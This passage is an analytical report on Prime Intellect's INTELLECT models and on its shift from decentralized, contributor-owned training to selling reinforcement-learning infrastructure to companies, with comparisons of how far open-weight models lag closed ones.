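|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
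| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the improvement there is less than one extra problem solved. The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, but the model did not learn to keep to the limit. They reasonably explain that QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little room for more improvement. Even so, INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the training system works and only weak evidence that it can produce a leading model.

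It was also only partly decentralized. Contributors did roughly four fifths of the computing, but only the central cluster updated the weights. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the network, but the acknowledgments list 18 contributors, two of whom seem, from their usernames, to be the report's own authors.

### INTELLECT-3 was not decentralized

INTELLECT-3, from late 2025, is the strongest of the three models but gives the least support to the founders' claim. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) that they trained it over two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. The cluster's 64 servers were connected by InfiniBand, the kind of fast link that DiLoCo was meant to make unnecessary. They do not say where the cluster was. Epoch AI also describes the run as centralized.

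Prime Intellect also did not pre-train INTELLECT-3. It started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model from Z.ai with 106 billion weights, about 12 billion of which are active at a time. It then trained this model on worked examples, many of them written by a version of R1, and after that used reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and beat Z.ai's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air by 8% on LiveCodeBench.

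| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Starting point | None | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air |
| Main training | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning |
| Where the weights changed | Contributors' servers on three continents | One trusted cluster | One cluster |
| Who generated the attempts | – | Outside contributors | The same cluster |
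| Decentralized? | Yes | Partly | No |

Transfer delays alone would not have prevented Prime Intellect from training INTELLECT-3 the way it trained INTELLECT-2. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 212 GB, which would need about 48 minutes to reach contributors at INTELLECT-2's average speed. A training step took about 25 minutes, and Senghaas and colleagues accepted attempts up to eight versions old. But each contributor would have needed at least three H100s to hold the model. A rented cluster was presumably quicker and simpler, and a company that wants a good model soon will usually choose one.

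### The founders' dates

The only date Weisser gave was for superintelligence, which he expected "in, like, probably the next decade", so by about 2035. In the discussion of training, neither founder said when an open model would reach the frontier or when a decentralized run would produce a frontier model. The plans for future work in the first two technical reports have no dates either, so they cannot be called late.

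Near the end of that discussion, Labenz summed up by saying there seemed to be a path to 100 billion weights, but perhaps not yet to a trillion. Weisser did not dispute this, but replied that scaling up R1's approach might lead to AGI without trillions of "active" parameters (weights). Models like R1 save calculation by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, 37 billion of 671 billion in R1's case. Weisser may be right, but this may not help much, because the machines that train such a model still have to store all its weights.

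He was bolder about the present, saying that open models had "officially" caught up with closed ones since R1. He said most closed companies, such as xAI and Anthropic, were now behind, and OpenAI's lead had shrunk from one or two years towards zero. Labenz immediately objected, saying that the lead was "down to months, not years", but that he would still choose OpenAI's o1 over R1 and would bet that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had something at R1's level internally.

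### Have open models kept pace?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that Labenz was right and Weisser was wrong. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights coming out. R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Weisser was also wrong about the size of the earlier lead, at least on this measure, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024. He had a better case against xAI and Anthropic, which had not yet released reasoning models, but both did so within the month.

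The gap has not closed since. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that these gaps are minimums, because the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The difference suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest, at 9.8 months, a month earlier, when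 DeepSeek released V3. Both may be right, because one release can change the figure by months. Weisser was speaking just after the most favorable release for open models in some time.

Open models have stayed a few months behind the best closed models. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

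### Is decentralized training the reason?

Neither Prime Intellect nor any other decentralized project has so far produced a model that appears in the timeline of key open models in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026). The timeline runs from Meta's LLaMA through Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and all of its models come from companies. The gap that Raschka measured would almost certainly be the same if INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 had never existed. Prime Intellect has mostly drawn on these companies' work rather than contributed to it, building its second and third models on work by Alibaba and Z.ai.

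In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs, including INTELLECT-1, had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, Epoch AI calculates that the gap would close in about five and a half years, in the early 2030s. It does not expect decentralized projects to gather as much compute as frontier models use this decade.

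This estimate supports Hagemann's claim more than it seems to, because Epoch AI does not think bandwidth is the main obstacle. Rounding the pseudo-gradients to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of them would make it possible to train a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. That would take about 64 times the compute, because a larger model also needs proportionally more text. A network called Templar was already training a model with 72 billion weights by similar means. Some of these techniques are unproven at scale or in combination, but there are enough of them that not all of them have to work.

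Weisser added that some of the biggest labs had contacted Prime Intellect about the same problem, but that they want to link their own data centers, because one place may not be able to supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

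Decentralized projects lack chips more than anything else. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a leading data center. Epoch AI looked at two precedents for how far such a network could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power that it would be able to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could have trained a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin miners earn money, however, while according to Weisser the people who had lent machines to Prime Intellect's runs up to February 2025 were unpaid and "more like friends and sponsors."

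## How their message changed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Weisser and Hagemann invited strangers to build AI models together and own them in common. By 2026 they were selling companies the means to train their own models. They justified both offers by citing the risk that a few labs will own AI. They used the word "own" throughout, but changed their minds about who should own it. Most of this change happened between the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The Environments Hub in the table is the company's site for sharing RL environments.

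| Statement | What is to be open | Who is to own it | Audience | Decentralized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, launch | Models | Everyone who contributes compute, code or money | Researchers, crypto investors | The means of building the models |
| February 2025, joint interview | Models and the network that trains them | Contributors, through tokens | People who follow AI closely | Central |
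| May 2025, INTELLECT-2 | A reasoning model and its training software | Contributors, in the talk for crypto developers | AI researchers, crypto developers | The main achievement |
| August 2025, Environments Hub | RL environments and training tools | No mention | Researchers, startups | In the background |
| February 2026, Training Data | Infrastructure like that of the big labs | Each company, its own model | Startups, large companies | Absent |
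| July 2026, funding post | Training tools and Prime Intellect's own models | Each customer, its own model | Businesses | Absent |

### A network owned by its contributors

The founders ended Prime Intellect's launch post by inviting readers to contribute compute or capital and "earn ownership in groundbreaking models." The protocol would reward contributors, let them govern the models together, and fund new models through "programmable licenses", presumably paid licenses that software enforces. The founders wanted people to develop language models like open-source software, with each training effort building on the last, an idea they took from the researcher Colin Raffel.

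The next day's press release, Prime Intellect (2024), was aimed more directly at crypto investors. Weisser promised anyone "a stake in the future of AI," and Einar Braathen, a partner at the crypto investor CoinFund, looked forward to "tokenized ownership." A token here is a tradable unit on a blockchain that can carry a vote or a claim on income, not a fragment of text read by a language model. CoinFund expected collective ownership to come "over time," after the compute market and the training software.

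Rowe's Fortune article from the same day doesn't mention tokens. She asked whether researchers would stay away from a platform where others could easily see their work. Weisser replied that many people want to build open models for ideological reasons but get no compute from their universities and don't want to start a company, and he offered them "a third model".

Weisser was most explicit about tokens in his February 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz asked whether people who lent compute would receive a resellable token that gave them a say in governance. Weisser said his Ethereum-like system was meant to be fully tokenized and open to anyone without permission, but he avoided giving a timeline. The planned foundation would govern it, and Prime Intellect would be one contributor among many. He said Vitalik Buterin couldn't stop Ethereum even if he wanted to, and he wanted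 the same to be true of his system.

Weisser also expected governments to inflate their currencies to pay people a basic income once AI had taken over much of the work, and thought savers would then look for something that holds its value. He said a currency backed by compute would be "harder" than ordinary money or Bitcoin because its holders could use the compute. This fits badly with Prime Intellect's stated goal of making compute too cheap to meter, since a coin that bought a fixed amount of compute would lose value as compute got cheaper. A claim on the network's income would avoid the problem. Weisser described that too, as owning "a piece of a superintelligent system", but he did not say whether the token would be a claim on income or on compute.

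On February 28, 2025, Prime Intellect announced that it had raised $15 million in its second funding round, led by the venture firm Founders Fund. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) described the company as building a peer-to-peer protocol for collectively creating and sharing "sovereign open-source AI".

The company's own announcement now reads quite differently. As of April 2026, Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) mentioned neither a protocol nor collective ownership. In it, the company promised a "full stack" for training and running AI agents and listed hosted evaluations, which it released in May 2026, among its next steps. The post also left out three investors on ChainCatcher's list, including Sandeep Nailwal of the crypto network Polygon, though its own list ended with "many others".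 Prime Intellect almost certainly rewrote the post later, so its title is poor evidence that the founders were already using the phrase "open superintelligence stack" in early 2025. The next title with that phrase on the company's blog is from March 2026.

### From lending computers to writing tasks

Decentralized training was most prominent in the spring of 2025, with INTELLECT-2. When Jaghouar and colleagues launched the run in April, they invited anyone to contribute without needing permission and said a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards was enough. They also wrote that the new reasoning methods gave decentralized training its first chance to reach the state of the art.

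In May, according to TBPN Digest, Weisser said the run cost roughly $100,000 and presented the company as a Western alternative to DeepSeek and to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. INTELLECT-2 was hardly a Western alternative, since it was Alibaba's QwQ-32B with further training. The phrase makes more sense as an ambition, and it probably appeals to companies that hesitate to depend on Chinese models, but it is a different ambition from a network that belongs to contributors everywhere. The older message still appeared that month, when blocmates' *What Is Prime Intellect?* (2025) told crypto readers that the protocol was "the final piece" of the plan.

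The Environments Hub, which opened on August 27, changed what Prime Intellect asked of its community. In *Environments Hub* (2025), the company argued that startups were building RL environments and selling them only to a few closed labs, and that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and private. The Hub would let anyone publish an environment, test models in it and use it for training. The company also wrote that access to models was no longer the biggest barrier, because open models with a trillion weights already existed, but that most people lacked the infrastructure and money to train and run them.

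Contributors now supplied tasks instead of computers, and the company paid them with bounties, stipends and free compute instead of a share in the models their work improved. This was more practical because writing an environment takes skill but no server full of H100s, so more people could take part. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (October 2025) reports more than 400 environments after two months, over 500 applicants for the company's residency, and hundreds of thousands of dollars committed in grants. INTELLECT-1 had 30 contributors of compute.

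The Hub is also a less certain defense against the closed labs than the company suggested, since those labs can presumably train on public environments too. In the Sequoia Capital interview of February 2026, Will Brown said that Prime Intellect worked with many people who make data and environments, and that some of them use RL to find faults in an environment before it goes into training "the next GPT or Claude model". Prime Intellect was therefore helping some suppliers to the closed labs, six months after it had warned about such suppliers.

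The titles on Prime Intellect's blog show an abrupt change in emphasis. Eight of the 17 posts up to July 2025 have "distributed" in the title, but none of the next 17 posts do, from the one on the Hub to June 2026.

### Every company its own lab

By December 2025 Weisser was talking mainly about applications. According to TBPN Digest, he said a company could build a specialized model for a few hundred thousand dollars and beat the frontier models at its own task. He gave Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Figma, which makes design software, as examples of companies that would do this. They already have users and can turn their products into RL environments.

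Hagemann gave the fullest version of this argument on Training Data, Sequoia's podcast. He said Prime Intellect wanted to give startups and large companies the infrastructure that is "locked behind the walls of the big labs." Anthropic can train its models to work well in Claude Code, its own coding product. As Claude Code becomes more popular, Anthropic has less reason to make the same models work well for rival coding startups. Those startups therefore need to be able to train models for their own products, as Cursor had done with Composer 1. This concrete argument about competition is much easier to check than the founders' claims about superintelligence.

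When asked about customers, Hagemann said the company had done large-scale pre-training "in the past" and that its history came from this work. He then described training some of the largest models of their type with Arcee AI, so he did not mean that the company had stopped. Neither he nor Brown mentioned decentralized training, crypto tokens or co-ownership, even when the host, Sonya Huang, asked at the end what the world would look like if everything went right. Hagemann answered that he didn't want all the future value of AI to be "just owned by the big labs", and that entrepreneurs and established companies should not "get steamrolled".

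Brown made the more idealistic remarks. He called open science a way for humanity to move forward and compared a customized model to an employee who has been at a company for 30 years, whose knowledge of it can be worth more than genius. He also said that many of the people they work with want to keep their environments private. A customer can build on an open model with open tools and still keep the result private.

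In July 2026 Prime Intellect announced its third funding round, $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The company offered customers "frontier models you own", trained on their own data, and called control of that training a "compounding moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. In 2024 the founders had wanted all efforts to be cumulative, so that everyone could build on everyone else's training, whereas a moat keeps the benefits of one company's training from its rivals. Dell Technologies Capital's *Building the Open Superintelligence Stack* described the founders as believing in intelligence that is "owned, not rented". AI Engineer framed its panel with Weisser that summer similarly, asking why a business should rent a general model for a narrow task.

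The latest public statements, from August to October 2026, come mostly from the company and are about products. In October it bought a startup to make models run faster. The *Prime Intellect* page on Product Hunt, a site for new products, advertises the open-source Prime Agent with a score of 95.5% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Prime Agent reached that score using Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Using a closed model is an odd way to advertise open AI, but Prime Agent works with any model, so its users can switch.

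### What happened to the protocol

Prime Intellect did build part of the protocol. According to Prime Intellect's *Protocol*, the documentation for its code, the system had five parts:

- Contracts on Ethereum handled the economic side.
- A discovery service let machines find one another.
- An orchestrator gave them work.
- Validators checked the work with random challenges.
- The workers ran each job in a sealed container.

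INTELLECT-2 ran on a test network of this kind. defi-kai's *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, an undated analysis written before INTELLECT-3, places the test network on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. It also describes a planned token that would give holders votes and a claim on the models. Payments to contributors had not started, and the token had not launched. Outsiders who downloaded the code could run it only locally, and the documentation warned that it was not ready for production.

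The protocol apparently never got further. A December 2025 listing of Prime Intellect's public code shows that it was last updated on July 23. The company archived the protocol's code on January 27, 2026, according to *Prime Protocol Development Setup*, which leaves it readable but closed to changes. Two weeks later, the company launched Lab, its training platform for companies.

There is no sign that Prime Intellect ever issued a token or opened the protocol to paying users. Neither founder seems to have explained publicly what became of the plan, though they may have done so on X. They have most likely shelved it, since the code is archived and the July 2026 announcement doesn't include the protocol in its list of next steps. Archiving code is not a formal cancellation, however, and the company could be continuing the work in private. Anyone can download the weights of INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2,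 including the people who lent machines to train them.

The founders never publicly resolved a problem with the plan. Owning a share of a model brings in little money if anyone may copy and run it for free. A license that makes users pay would earn the owners something, but it would also make the model less open. Collective governance of an open model is easier to imagine, because contributors could still vote on what to train next.

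### Why the message changed

The company has given one explanation, which is technical. In its July 2026 announcement, it wrote that pre-training had concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs, and that "RL breaks that open". This is a good reason to sell RL tools when strong open models are available as a starting point. But if Chinese companies are giving away better models than strangers could make by pooling their computers, the strangers have much less reason to do so.

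But the move to RL can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 both founders argued that RL suits scattered computers better than pre-training does, so the move should have strengthened the case for decentralization.

The other explanations are inferences, and the most convincing is paying customers. Prime Intellect says that demand grew to over $100 million in annualized revenue "in under a year", which puts the start of that growth after July 2025, when work on the protocol's public code stopped. Customers with confidential data have good reason to avoid strangers' machines, and they pay immediately, whereas a token might have paid contributors at some unknown date. The revenue alone doesn't prove this explanation, because it also includes plain GPU rentals, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, and the company was renting out GPUs before the message changed.

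The change in investors probably explains less of the change in message than it seems to. Many of the first round's investors came from crypto, while NVIDIA, Intel and Dell joined the third. But Founders Fund led the second round when the company still presented itself as a protocol, and the founders had adopted the new message months before the third. The message more likely attracted the investors than came from them. Shareholders do have an interest in the outcome, because a token with a claim on the models would give some of the models' value to people who hold no shares.

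Differences in audience explain some of the contrasts, such as the one between the two talks in May 2025. They may also partly explain what Hagemann left unsaid on Sequoia's podcast, whose listeners are mostly founders and investors. They can't explain why the company archived the code. Radical Ventures, which led the third round, still uses the old description, "decentralized infrastructure", and credits the product with up to 96% compute utilization across several continents. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the 96% figure was for machines within the United States.

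### What stayed the same

The founders have kept the compute market, and they still publish models and training software and describe the closed labs as the opponent. Weisser has not softened his warning about concentration, which he repeated to Gabriele in March 2026, two months after the company archived the protocol.

Hagemann's message has become narrower. In February 2025 he feared a single superintelligence, and a year later he was worried about the big labs taking the profits in every industry. Selling RL tools to thousands of companies is a sensible answer to the second worry. It does less about the first, because a small model that excels at searching spreadsheets doesn't protect its owner from a superintelligence. Selling to companies also leaves out people who don't own one. Under the 2024 plan they could have earned a share by contributing code or compute, but the 2026 announcement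 has no equivalent offer.
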